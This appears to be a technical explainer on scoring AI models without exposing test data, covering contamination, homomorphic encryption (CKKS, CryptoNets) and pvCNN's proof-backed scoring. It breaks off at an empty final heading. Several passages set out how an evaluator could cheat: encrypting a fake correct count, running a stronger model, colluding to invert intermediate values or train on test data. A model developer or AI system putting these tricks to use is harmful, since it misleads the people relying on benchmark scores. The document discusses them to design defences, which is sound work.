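# Scoring AI models on encrypted or noise-perturbed test data

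## Why hide test data from the evaluator, and two ways to do it

Anyone who can read a test question can later train an AI model on it, and a high score may then reflect memory instead of ability. Encrypted evaluation and noise-perturbed evaluation address this problem by scoring a model without showing the test questions to whoever runs it. In encrypted evaluation, the owner of the questions encrypts them, and the model computes directly on the encrypted version. In noise-perturbed evaluation, the owner randomly changes the questions or their answers before handing them over.

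### Benchmarks and contamination

A benchmark is a set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues distinguish a benchmark's content from its design. The content is the questions, the answer key, the marking rule and the formula for the overall score, while the design is the ability the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does. The most common overall score is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.

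Contamination is the presence of test samples in a model's training data. It often happens unintentionally, because developers train on text from the public web, where many benchmarks are published. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from open-source projects, is a recent case. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorized material. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original bug fix or word-for-word details of the task description. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly for this reason and partly because many of its tests rejected correct solutions.

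Developers can still obtain test questions that are kept off the web. Most leading models run on their developers' machines, and outsiders reach them through an API, an interface that takes in a question and returns the model's answer. Every call contains the full question, so the developer can log it, as Truong and colleagues point out. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much test data was exposed to OpenAI during ChatGPT's first year. In 90 of 212 relevant papers, researchers had entered test data into the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on it. That came to about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. The figure leaves out API traffic, which OpenAI's policy excluded from training, and OpenAI may have trained on far less of the data than its terms allowed.

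Sending test questions to a model may do harm even without the answers, which are often left out. Balloccu and colleagues cite evidence that training on test-like text with instructions improves performance even when the answers are missing. Some of the papers they surveyed had included the answers in their prompts. A developer with a set of good questions can also pay someone to answer them.

Test data is usually protected by having the company that runs the model promise not to keep it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes the ARC-AGI abstract reasoning puzzles, requires this of every company whose model it tests under its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*. The foundation acknowledges in the policy that some leakage is still possible over time, so it calls these tasks "semi-private" and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. According to *ARC Prize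 2025* (2026), the second version, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 semi-private tasks and another 120 that are never sent to a commercial API. This protection also depends on the company's agreement. The foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic's terms for the model required data retention, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much contamination inflates a score by deliberately contaminating models. They trained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Each copy contained 5,000 problems with worked solutions. They kept the total amount of training text the same for each model size.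 With up to 10 copies, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline. At around 100 copies, roughly 2 percent of the training text for the largest model, scores jumped to the ceiling.

The gain came entirely from memorisation. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the contaminated models scored 0.04 percent or less, no better than clean ones. A single copy had no visible effect on accuracy, but it led almost all models to predict the test text better than the researchers' extrapolation allowed for any amount of training on clean data. The thresholds are hard to apply to frontier models, which are thousands of times larger. In these experiments, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, which suggests a greater danger at scale, but further training on fresh text weakened the effect.

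### Who wants what hidden from whom

Every system for private scoring has three roles. The data provider owns the test samples and wants to keep them secret. The model owner owns the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and usually wants to keep those secret too. The evaluator, whose machine runs the model on the protected samples, is often the model owner and sometimes a third party.

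Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024), in *TRUCE*, a paper on private benchmarking from Microsoft Research India, describe three existing arrangements. Each of them gives someone access to a secret that belongs to someone else:

| Who runs the model | Who can read the samples | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The model owner, through an API | Data provider and model owner | Model owner |
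| The data provider, on its own machines | Data provider | Data provider and model owner |
| A third party | Data provider and third party | Model owner and third party |

If the weights are public, the data provider can download the model and test it on its own computers. Testing is harder when the model and the test data are both secret and their owners do not trust each other and cannot agree on a third party. Encryption and noise are meant for this case, as are secure multi-party computation and secure enclaves. In secure multi-party computation, the parties compute a joint result by exchanging messages that do not reveal their inputs. Secure enclaves are hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory.

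The protection a data provider needs depends on what the evaluator is willing to do. An honest-but-curious evaluator follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from everything it sees. Rajore and colleagues call this behaviour "semi-honest" and note that the most efficient multi-party systems typically assume it. A malicious evaluator may depart from the protocol in any way, for instance by running a stronger model than the one under test or inventing the answers.

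The weaker assumption, that the company is honest but curious, covers much of the contamination problem. It describes a company that runs the test faithfully but keeps the logs and later trains on them, and hiding the samples from such a company prevents the leak. But a company that wants a better score today has a motive to be malicious, and hiding the samples doesn't show that it ran the right model.

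### Computing on encrypted data

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but someone has to decrypt the data before a program can use it. Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a program compute directly on ciphertexts, the encrypted form of the data, and decrypting the result gives the answer for the original data. *A review of homomorphic encryption and software tools* (Aslett, Esperança and Holmes, 2015) gives a simple example in which 2 and 3 are encrypted separately, the two ciphertexts are added, and the sum decrypts to 5.

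Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos proposed the idea of computing on encrypted data in 1978. For three decades, the known schemes could add or multiply but not do both without limit, until Craig Gentry solved the problem in 2009. Schemes that support computations of any length are called fully homomorphic encryption (FHE).

An HE scheme consists of four operations, which *A Survey on Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* (2017) calls KeyGen, Enc, Eval and Dec:

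1. KeyGen generates the keys: a secret key *sk* for decrypting, a public key *pk* for encrypting, and usually some evaluation keys, which help with the computation and decrypt nothing.
2. Enc turns a message *m* into a ciphertext with the help of the public key.
3. Eval applies a function *f* to the ciphertext and produces a new ciphertext. It does not need the secret key.
4. Dec recovers a message from a ciphertext with the help of the secret key.

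The first, second and fourth exist in any public-key encryption. Eval is what HE adds, and the scheme has to satisfy

Dec(*sk*, Eval(*f*, Enc(*pk*, *m*))) ≈ *f*(*m*).

For a benchmark, *m* is a test sample and *f* is the model. The data provider must run KeyGen, because the secret key decrypts every ciphertext under that key pair, both inputs and results. If the evaluator generated the keys, it could decrypt the test samples. So the data provider keeps the secret key and sends out the public key, the evaluation keys and the encrypted samples. The model's answers come back encrypted under the same key, so only the data provider can read them. It then scores them against reference answers it has never shared. The model owner has to trust that scoring or ask for proof of it.

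Encryption also has to be randomized, so that the same message gives a different ciphertext each time. Otherwise an evaluator could encrypt likely questions with the public key and look for matches among the ciphertexts it received.

### A linear classifier by hand

A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The sign of the total determines the class. Suppose the model owner is also the evaluator and holds the weights (2, −1) and the bias 4. The data provider holds the test sample (3, 5). Without encryption, the total would be 2 × 3 − 1 × 5 + 4 = 5. In the table, [3] stands for a ciphertext that decrypts to 3.

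| Party | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data provider | Encrypts the two inputs | [3] and [5] |
| Evaluator | Multiplies [3] by the constant 2 | [6] |
| Evaluator | Multiplies [5] by the constant −1 | [−5] |
| Evaluator | Adds the two ciphertexts | [1] |
| Evaluator | Adds the constant 4 | [5] |
| Data provider | Decrypts | 5 |

The bracketed numbers are for the reader; the evaluator sees only long strings of random-looking digits, and the final [5] looks nothing like the [5] that came in. The model's weights stay unencrypted on the evaluator's own machine, because HE schemes can combine a ciphertext with an ordinary number. Multiplying a ciphertext by an ordinary number also takes less computation than multiplying two ciphertexts, which, as *Orion* (2023) explains for one widely used scheme, requires a slow extra step called key switching. A third party running the model would see the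 weights unless the model owner encrypted them too.

The data provider learns the total, 5, which reveals a little about the weights. Because this model is so small, the provider could work out both weights and the bias by submitting the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which would return 4, 6 and 3. HE hides the inputs from the evaluator, but the outputs still reveal information about the model, as they do with an ordinary API.

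The last step of the classification, checking whether 5 is positive, happens after decryption, so it doesn't matter that a comparison is neither an addition nor a multiplication. But between its layers, a neural network applies functions such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The evaluator has to compute these functions while the data is still encrypted. The standard solution is polynomial approximation, in which the designers replace each function with a polynomial, which needs only additions and multiplications. A polynomial of higher degree can follow the original function more closely, but it takes more multiplications, and the number of multiplications in a row is limited in HE.

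### Ciphertext noise, depth and CKKS

Most encrypted neural networks use CKKS, a scheme named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It works with real numbers and gives approximate results, to a precision the user sets in advance (*Low-Latency Bootstrapping for CKKS using Roots of Unity*, 2026). Other schemes, such as BFV and BGV, compute exactly on whole numbers. *HE-PIM* (2026), a study of HE on specialised memory hardware, describes CKKS as well suited to encrypted neural networks. One CKKS ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers in separate slots, and a single operation acts on all of them at once.

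Every ciphertext in these schemes contains ciphertext noise, a small random error that Enc adds deliberately. Without it, anyone with the public key could solve for the secret key by ordinary algebra. CKKS first multiplies each message by a large scale factor so that the error affects only the last digits. With a scale of 1,000, the number 3 becomes 3,000, and an error of 2 makes it 3,002. The number 5 with an error of −1 becomes 4,999. Multiplying the two ciphertexts multiplies these hidden values, which gives 15,006,998. The evaluator then restores the scale by dividing by 1,000, which is called rescaling, and gets about 15,007. The data provider decrypts this as 15.007 instead of 15, so the error in the scaled value has grown from 2 and −1 to 7. Real systems use scales of many millions or more, so their errors are much smaller, but they grow in the same way and make the result useless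 if they become too large.

Each rescaling also uses up part of the ciphertext's modulus, the large number that sets the range of its arithmetic, so a fresh ciphertext starts with a fixed number of levels. *Secure numerical simulations using fully homomorphic encryption* (2024) states that in CKKS a multiplication uses one level, an addition typically uses none, and no further multiplication is possible at level zero. The number of levels a computation needs therefore depends on its multiplicative depth, the length of its longest chain of successive multiplications. The linear classifier has two multiplications but a depth of one, because neither depends on the other. Computing *x*⁸ by multiplying by *x* seven times has a depth of seven, while squaring three times gives the same result at a depth of three. Designers of encrypted networks put much of their effort into reducing depth, because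 more levels require larger ciphertexts and make every operation slower.

When the levels run out, the evaluator can refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping, which needs no secret key. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) explains that in CKKS this resets the modulus to a larger value, so the computation can continue. Bootstrapping takes a lot of computation and uses levels itself, typically 13 to 15 according to *Orion*, so the parameters have to leave room for it. It is getting faster, and *TUTTI* (2026) reports parallel CKKS bootstrapping in under 3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The total bootstrapping time for a whole model also depends on how many numbers each refresh covers and how many refreshes the model needs.

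### Noise added to the samples

In the second method, the data provider adds sample noise, which is randomness that hides the original, to the test sample or its answer. For an image, this could mean adding a random amount to every pixel, and for a text, replacing some words. The method needs no cryptography, so the evaluator receives the altered sample in readable form and can run its ordinary model on it at about the usual speed.

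Adding noise reduces accuracy. Suppose the data provider in the example above sends (3.5, 4) in place of (3, 5). The classifier gives 2 × 3.5 − 4 + 4 = 7 instead of 5, and the class is still correct. If the noise instead produces (2, 8.5), the total is −0.5 and the class is wrong. More noise hides the sample better but causes more such errors.

Local differential privacy is a way to state how well the noise hides the sample. Let *R* be the random procedure that the data provider applies. *R* satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every two possible originals *x* and *x*′ and every set *S* of possible outputs,

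Pr[*R*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*R*(*x*′) ∈ *S*].

The probability that the evaluator receives any given noisy version is at most e^ε times as high for one original as for any other. "Local" means that the data provider adds the noise before the data leaves its machine, so the provider doesn't have to trust anyone else to add it.

For example, a data provider might report the true answer to a yes-or-no question with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. An evaluator who thought both answers equally likely can be at most 75 percent sure after seeing the report. At ε = 0, the evaluator would learn nothing from the report. At ε = 10, the ratio may reach about 22,000, and the same evaluator could become more than 99.99 percent sure. A claim that a system "satisfies local differential privacy" therefore means very little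 unless the reader knows ε and what counts as one original, since a guarantee for each word is much weaker than a guarantee for a whole question.

Releasing the same sample repeatedly with fresh noise weakens the guarantee further, which matters for benchmarks because data providers use the same test on many models. If a provider adds fresh noise to a sample for each of ten evaluators at ε = 1, and the ten compare their copies, the guarantee weakens to ε = 10. Sending everyone the same noised copy avoids this, but that copy is a fixed, readable test item that an evaluator can train on.

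Sample noise and ciphertext noise are unrelated, although the literature calls both "noise". The encryption algorithm adds ciphertext noise to keep the key safe, and the user wants it to have no visible effect on the answer. The data provider adds sample noise to obscure the question, and nobody removes it before the model runs.

### Three questions for each system

The score may differ from the plain score, which is what the unaltered model would get on the unaltered samples. An encrypted model can score lower because polynomials have replaced some of its functions, or because the small errors of CKKS change a close decision. Adding noise can lower the score because the model receives different inputs. If the loss varies from model to model, it can put them in the wrong order, though a constant loss would do little harm to a ranking.

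Whether a method is practical depends on the time per sample, the amount of data the parties exchange and the price of the hardware, all compared with an ordinary run. A method can seem practical when tested on a single small image and still be impractical for a benchmark of several thousand long questions.

Who could still learn the samples depends on whether the evaluator is honest but curious or malicious, who holds the secret key, and, for noise, the size of epsilon. Even people who never handle the protected data may learn something about the samples from a published score.

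## CryptoNets: classifying encrypted handwritten digits

Unlike the linear classifier above, a neural network has several layers, and the functions between them make encrypted scoring difficult. CryptoNets, which Microsoft researchers presented in 2016, was the first well-known system to handle these functions. It classified images from MNIST, a public benchmark with a test set of 10,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The researchers wanted to protect medical and financial data, but a data provider could score a model on secret test images in the same way.

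### The proposal of 2014 and the system of 2016

*Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and colleagues, 2014) proposed replacing functions that are hard to compute on encrypted data with polynomials, so that the data owner could send encrypted data and receive an encrypted prediction in a single exchange. It describes an earlier design, from 2007, in which the evaluator sent the encrypted input of each such function back to the data owner, who decrypted it, applied the function, encrypted the result and returned it. This took many rounds of messages and revealed information about the model.

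They proved that this is possible in principle. If every function in a network is continuous and the inputs stay within a bounded range, a polynomial can approximate the whole network to any desired accuracy. The difficulty is that the polynomial's degree grows exponentially with the number of layers. If each of *l* layers uses a polynomial of degree *d*, the network has degree *d*^*l*, so two layers of squares give degree 4 and ten layers give degree 1,024. They therefore recommended shallow networks, which a developer can train to imitate a deeper one. The paper contains no experiments, only a conjecture that encrypted prediction might be feasible for medical and financial uses.

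Two years later, *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) presented a working system that reached 99 percent accuracy on MNIST and made about 59,000 predictions per hour on a single PC.

### A complete scoring run

When it makes predictions, the CryptoNets network consists of three sets of weighted sums, with a squaring step after the first and another after the second. A scoring run on a secret test set would go as follows:

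1. The data provider generates the keys, encrypts the pixels of the test images and sends them to the evaluator with the public key and the evaluation keys. It keeps the secret key and the labels.
2. The evaluator multiplies the encrypted pixels by the model's unencrypted weights and adds up the products, as in the linear classifier.
3. It squares each of the resulting sums by multiplying the ciphertext by itself.
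4. It computes a second set of weighted sums from the squares, and squares those too.
5. A last set of weighted sums gives ten encrypted scores for each image, one per digit. The evaluator sends them back.
6. The data provider decrypts the ten scores, takes the largest as the model's answer and compares it with the label. The accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of images.

If the scores for one image decrypt to 41 for the digit 3, 37 for the digit 8 and less for the rest, the model's answer is 3. Networks often end with a function that turns such scores into probabilities. The evaluator can leave out this function because it doesn't change which score is largest.

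CryptoNets predates CKKS, so it used a scheme that computes exactly on whole numbers, which required rounding the pixels and weights. The decrypted scores were exactly those the rounded network would have given without encryption. CKKS introduces a small error in the scores, which changes the predicted digit only if it is larger than the gap between the two highest scores.

### Why the data provider picks the largest score

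Picking the largest of ten numbers is almost instant on ordinary data but takes a lot of computation under encryption, because the evaluator would have to approximate the sign function (1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative ones) and apply it to the difference between two scores. The approximation in *Orion* chains three polynomials, of degrees 15, 15 and 27, and uses 13 levels.

The data provider could nevertheless send the labels in encrypted form and have the evaluator score the answers. Each label would be a list of ten numbers, with 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. The evaluator would compute a similar list with 1 for the model's answer, multiply the two lists position by position and add up the products. The sum is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Adding these sums over all the images gives an encrypted count of correct answers, and the data provider would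 decrypt only that count.

This would hide the individual scores, which reveal information about the model, but it would need a much deeper computation. Ten scores form 45 pairs, and the evaluator could compare all of them in parallel at a depth of 13. Combining the nine comparisons for each digit would take four more levels, and multiplying by the label would take another. The marking would therefore take 18 levels, while a small MNIST network takes about five. The approximate sign function is also unreliable when two scores are nearly equal.

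Encrypted marking also makes cheating easier. The evaluator has the public key, so it could encrypt the number 10,000 and return that as the count. In the basic run, it would have to return ten plausible scores for each image without seeing the image or the label, and guessing would classify only about 10 percent of the images correctly. In either version, the evaluator could still run a better model than the one under test, and detecting this would require a proof of the computation.

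### Squares in place of ReLU and max pooling

Two standard parts of an image classifier depend on comparisons. ReLU checks whether a number is negative, and max pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small group of neighbours. CryptoNets replaced max pooling with a sum over the group, which needs only additions. Later systems, including *Orion*, use the average, which is the sum multiplied by a constant.

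CryptoNets replaced ReLU with the square function, *x*². Without a nonlinear function between them, successive layers of weighted sums collapse into one, and the network is no more capable than a linear classifier. Squaring takes the least computation of any suitable function, just one multiplication, and according to *PAPER* (2025), its multiplicative depth of one is the theoretical minimum.

*Orion* includes a three-layer MNIST network that uses squaring as its activation function. The network has a depth of five, with one level for each of its three sets of weights and one for each of its two squarings. A ReLU would take 14 levels instead of one, because it requires the sign function and another multiplication. ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier that researchers often use to test encrypted systems, applies ReLU 19 times, which accounts for 266 of its 287 levels in *Orion*. Replacing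 each ReLU with a squaring would reduce the total to about 40.

But a square approximates ReLU poorly. It turns −3 into 9, where ReLU gives 0. Repeated squaring also makes large numbers grow quickly. An input of 10 becomes 100 after one squaring, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three, unless the weights in between shrink it. Li, Wu and Miao (2026) point out in *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* that simply swapping squares into a trained network can shift its decisions substantially. CryptoNets avoided this by training with squares from the start, which works well in a shallow network. In *Activate Me!* (2025), squares gave the best accuracy of the options tested on LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, but were hard to use in deep models.

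The alternative is to approximate ReLU with a polynomial of higher degree. *CryptoDL* (2017) reached 99.52 percent on MNIST by training networks with low-degree approximations. Such a polynomial is close to ReLU only within a chosen range, and an input outside that range can produce a value far from ReLU's. Designers therefore measure the range on sample data and scale the inputs to fit. When the test data is secret, the evaluator has to choose the range in advance from other images and cannot see when a test image exceeds it.

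### Thousands of images in one ciphertext

The homomorphic scheme in CryptoNets allowed one ciphertext to hold 4,096 numbers, each in its own slot, and each slot was used for a different image. The first ciphertext held the top-left pixel of every image, the next held the neighbouring pixel, and so on for all 784 pixels. When the evaluator multiplied the first ciphertext by a weight, it multiplied the top-left pixel of every image at once. The numbers never had to move between slots, because each image kept the same slot in every ciphertext.

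A batch of 4,096 images took 250 seconds to pass through the network, or about 0.06 seconds per image, which gives the 59,000 predictions per hour. A part-filled batch takes as long as a full one, so a single image would also take 250 seconds. The 10,000 MNIST test images need three batches and would take 750 seconds (12.5 minutes), plus the time for encryption and decryption.

A long wait for one answer matters little for a benchmark, because the data provider has all the images at the start and needs only the total at the end. It is a serious drawback for a doctor with one patient. This kind of packing also requires the images to share one key, which is possible in a benchmark because they all belong to one party.

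Much of the later research tried to classify single images faster instead. *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (Brutzkus, Elisha and Gilad-Bachrach, 2018) reduced the waiting time more than tenfold. Systems designed for this usually put many pixels of the same image into one ciphertext. To add numbers within a ciphertext, the evaluator then needs rotations, which are slow operations that shift numbers from slot to slot. *Orion* classifies one MNIST image in 0.23 to 0.29 seconds with its smaller networks, on a single processor thread. At that rate, classifying the test set one image at a time would still take 38 to 48 minutes, longer than CryptoNets needed in 2016.

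Changke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NPUFHE*, combined the two approaches on an Ascend 910B4, a Huawei AI chip. They put eight MNIST images into each ciphertext and needed 0.02 seconds per image, so 10,000 images would take about three minutes. Accuracy on 1,000 test images was 98.20 percent both with and without encryption. Their network also uses exact squares, so encryption did not require approximating the activation function.

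### Larger images and deeper networks

CryptoNets and its first successors handled only shallow networks, partly because bootstrapping was too slow. The usual test for deeper networks is ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, also with 10,000 test images. Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy (2026) report in *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* that classifying an encrypted image took 2,271 seconds in 2022, at 91.31 percent accuracy, and 255 seconds in 2023. Changke and colleagues reduced this to 9.87 seconds, with 19 bootstrapping operations per image.

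The table gives encrypted accuracy beside the accuracy of the unencrypted model. ImageNet is a harder benchmark of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The *FHEON* (2025) and *Orion* results come from general tools for building encrypted networks, and the *NeuJeans* results come from a system for graphics processors. *NeuJeans* dates from 2023, but the table includes it because it reports encrypted ImageNet accuracy on thousands of images.

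| System | Network and benchmark | Encrypted accuracy | Unencrypted accuracy | Images run encrypted | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changke and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.21% | 92.41% | Not stated | 9.87 s |
| *FHEON* | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 92.8% | 560 | 403 s |
| *Orion* | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 93.40% | 93.21% | 1,000 | 618 s |
| *Orion* | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 94.50% | 94.53% | 1,000 | 589 s |
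| *NeuJeans* | ResNet-18 with squares, ImageNet | 66.4% | 66.4% | 3,000 | 5.35 s |
| *NeuJeans* | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.1% | 76.4% | 3,000 | 56 s |

On CIFAR-10, the encrypted and unencrypted scores are within a percentage point of each other. But many of the encrypted scores come from small samples, so chance alone could explain differences of this size. With 560 images and a true accuracy of 92 percent, the measured accuracy typically varies by about 1.2 points. *Orion* also ran a network called MobileNet on 100 images from a reduced version of ImageNet. The network scored 62 percent encrypted and 56.31 percent unencrypted. The sample must have been easy, since encryption doesn't make a model more accurate.

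At 9.87 seconds per image, the full CIFAR-10 test set would take Changke and colleagues' system about 27 hours on one chip. Njungle and colleagues returned to large batches, processing 512 images at a time on an ordinary server processor. Their system needed 8.86 seconds per image, or about 25 hours for the test set, and 99 gigabytes of memory. They list testing one organisation's model on another's data as a use for such systems. With *Cheddar* (2024), a software library for graphics processors, ResNet-20 took 1.5 seconds to classify one encrypted image on an Nvidia A100, or a little over four hours for 10,000.

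Scoring on ImageNet takes much longer. Its usual test set has 50,000 images, so scoring ResNet-50 would take about a month on the single A100 used in *NeuJeans*. An evaluator could divide the images among many processors, since each image is a separate computation. *Orion* ran only one image through ResNet-50 because it took almost nine hours on one processor thread.

Some faster systems encrypt only part of the computation. *Pacifo* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) classifies an image with ResNet-20 in 16.9 seconds this way. The client runs the first layers on unencrypted data and encrypts their output. *PRICE* (2026) also extracts features from the image before encrypting them. For a benchmark, the data provider would need a copy of those first layers. That is acceptable if they come from a public model, but not if the model owner wants to keep all the weights secret.

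### The score of an altered network

CryptoNets measured the accuracy of a network built to run on encrypted data. A company that wants to score its existing classifier this way would have to alter it first, and the score would apply to the altered version.

In *Peregrine*, Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced each activation function in trained networks with a polynomial of degree 4 and max pooling with average pooling, then briefly trained the networks further. On CIFAR-10, three ResNets scored 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than before. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 fell from 69.8 to 67.8 percent, MobileNetV1 from 70.7 to 68.7 and MobileNetV2 from 71.9 to 70.1.

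These three losses are nearly equal, so the order of the models stays the same. The scores would mislead only if compared with ordinary ones. For example, the altered MobileNetV1, at 68.7 percent, appears worse than the original ResNet-18, although the original MobileNetV1 is better.

The accuracy losses are less even in *Orion*, which tested CIFAR-10 networks with ReLU and with SiLU, a smoother function whose approximation needed half the depth. Without encryption, switching from ReLU to SiLU lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 94.53 to 92.27 percent and ResNet-20's from 93.21 to 92.61. A data provider who saw only the SiLU scores would have wrongly ranked ResNet-20 above VGG-16, which is the better model with ReLU, though the gap with SiLU is small enough that another training run might reverse it.

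*NeuJeans* helps separate the effect of altering the network from that of computing on encrypted data. ResNet-18 trained with squares scored 66.4 percent both with and without encryption, so encryption itself did not reduce accuracy. The version with ReLU scored higher unencrypted, at 67.2 percent, but fell below the network with squares when encrypted, to 64.8 percent, because the encrypted run replaced the ReLU it had been trained with by a polynomial.

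Li, Wu and Miao tried to alter the model without retraining it. They replaced ReLU with a quadratic polynomial and chose its coefficients to preserve the model's final answers on a set of sample inputs, even if the values inside the network changed. On three benchmarks, the polynomial model was equally accurate with and without encryption. The method works only when a single layer is replaced, and it guarantees the same answers only on the samples used to choose the coefficients.

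For deeper networks, the model owner could run the original and altered versions on a public test set and publish both scores. The data provider could then use the difference to estimate how much the alteration lowers the score, although the drop on the secret images might be larger or smaller.

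## pvCNN: encrypted test images with a proof of the score

A data provider who decrypts a model's answers, as in a CryptoNets run, can count the correct ones but can't tell which model produced them. Everyone else has to trust the published score. *pvCNN* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2022) combines encryption with a proof that the score comes from a particular model and set of images. It is designed for a marketplace where a developer sells a convolutional neural network (CNN), a common type of image classifier, without revealing its weights. Outside testers check the classifier on their own images, which they encrypt so that the developer can't tailor the model to them.

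### The four parties and the workflow

The testers provide the data, and each has its own key pair. The developer owns the model and runs the first part of it. A service provider with powerful computers runs the rest. The fourth party, a public platform such as the model-sharing website Kaggle, stores the scores and the evidence for them.

Weng and colleagues assume that the developer and the service provider may be malicious and may also try to learn the test images. They assume that the testers supply correct labels and that the platform and its users are honest.

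The workflow relies on commitments. A commitment is a string that a party computes from its data and publishes. It doesn't reveal the data, but the party cannot later pass off different data as the original. A test then goes as follows:

1. Each tester publishes a commitment to its test data and uploads the images to a public server, encrypted under its own public key. The labels stay unencrypted.
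2. The developer splits its trained network into two parts, called PriorNet and LaterNet. It keeps the first part, sends the second to the service provider and publishes a commitment to each.
3. The developer downloads the encrypted images, runs the first part on them and produces a proof that it did so correctly.
4. Re-encryption converts the output, which is still under the tester's key, into a ciphertext under the service provider's key.
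5. The service provider decrypts these intermediate values, runs the second part on them in readable form and produces a proof of its own.
6. The service provider compares the predicted classes with the labels and sends the proportion of correct answers to the platform.
7. The computers that maintain the platform combine the proofs from different testers into one, check it and vote on whether it is valid. A buyer only has to look up the result.

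With re-encryption, the tester doesn't have to be online during each test. Without it, the tester would have to decrypt the intermediate values and pass them on. In a typical re-encryption scheme, the tester makes a conversion key once, from its own secret key and the service provider's public key. Whoever holds the conversion key can turn a ciphertext for the tester into one for the service provider without seeing the message.

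### Why the developer splits the network

Weng and colleagues considered running the whole network on encrypted images but estimated that this would be 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than an ordinary run. Proving that a computation on ciphertexts is correct also takes much more work than proving the same computation on ordinary numbers. They therefore used encryption only for the first part of the network, whereas some of the faster systems described above use it only for the later layers.

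The split also preserves more of the original model, since only the first part replaces ReLU with the polynomial *x*² + *x*. The second part keeps ReLU because the service provider works on unencrypted numbers there.

The table shows how long part of LeNet-5 took to run on one encrypted image of a handwritten digit, depending on where the encrypted part ended. LeNet-5 is a small network with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input.

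| Last encrypted layer | Time per image | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 13.0 s | 5 MB |
| Second convolutional layer | 46.1 s | 84 MB |
| First fully connected layer | 53.7 s | 1,702 MB |
| Third fully connected layer (the last) | 56.3 s | 2,063 MB |

A very early split saves about three quarters of the time, but a split after the second convolutional layer still takes the developer 82 percent of the time that encrypting every layer would take. For a network this small, the split saves much more storage than time, unless it comes so early that the service provider receives values close to the original image.

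### Recovering images from the intermediate values

The service provider never receives the images, but the intermediate values may contain most of the same information. The paper's main example splits LeNet-5 after the first pooling layer, by which point the network has turned a 32 by 32 pixel image (1,024 numbers) into six 14 by 14 grids (1,176 numbers). The output has more numbers than the input, so the first part of the network may not have discarded much detail.

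Reconstructing an input from such values is called model inversion. He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model inversion attacks against collaborative inference*, split a network between several participants and found that one malicious participant could accurately recover any input. In one version, the attacker trains a substitute for the first part of the network without knowing its weights.

Weng and colleagues cite this attack and suggest that the developer either split the network at a deeper layer, which they expect to leak less, or train the network in advance to make its intermediate values harder to invert. They test neither defence. A deeper split alone may not be enough, since Dong and Yin (2022), in *Data-Free Model Inversion to Split Computing*, recovered images from the intermediate values of deep networks trained on ImageNet. They divided each network into shallow blocks and inverted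 the blocks one at a time, without using real images. Chen (2024), in *DIA Diffusion based Inverse Network Attack on Collaborative Inference*, found that vision transformers, a newer type of image model, were much more vulnerable than convolutional networks.

### Collusion between the developer and the service provider

The threat model allows the developer and the service provider to collude in faking proofs. It assumes that the service provider cannot obtain the first part's weights through this collusion, because the developer has no reason to share them. But the service provider could send the decrypted intermediate values to the developer, which already has those weights and can use them to invert the values. The developer has a motive to ask for this because it wants a high score, and the service provider works on its behalf.

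The paper's privacy theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes an optimal split and an adversary who lacks the weights of the first part. The developer has those weights and also chooses the split, so a dishonest developer could choose an early one.

Re-encryption may expose the images even more easily. A typical conversion key works on every ciphertext under the tester's key, including the encrypted images on the public server. A developer who holds the conversion key can convert those images directly, and the service provider can then decrypt them without any inversion. It would be safer to give the conversion key to the platform, which Weng and colleagues assume to be honest. The platform would have to check the developer's proof before converting anything, because the developer could otherwise submit the encrypted images as its "output".

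Even if inversion were impossible, collusion could still contaminate the model. The service provider holds the intermediate values for every test image and the labels are public, so together they form a labelled training set for the second part of the network. The developer could leave the first part unchanged, train the second part on this set and submit the result as a new version. The commitments prevent this in the first test, but not when the testers reuse their images.

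### What public labels reveal

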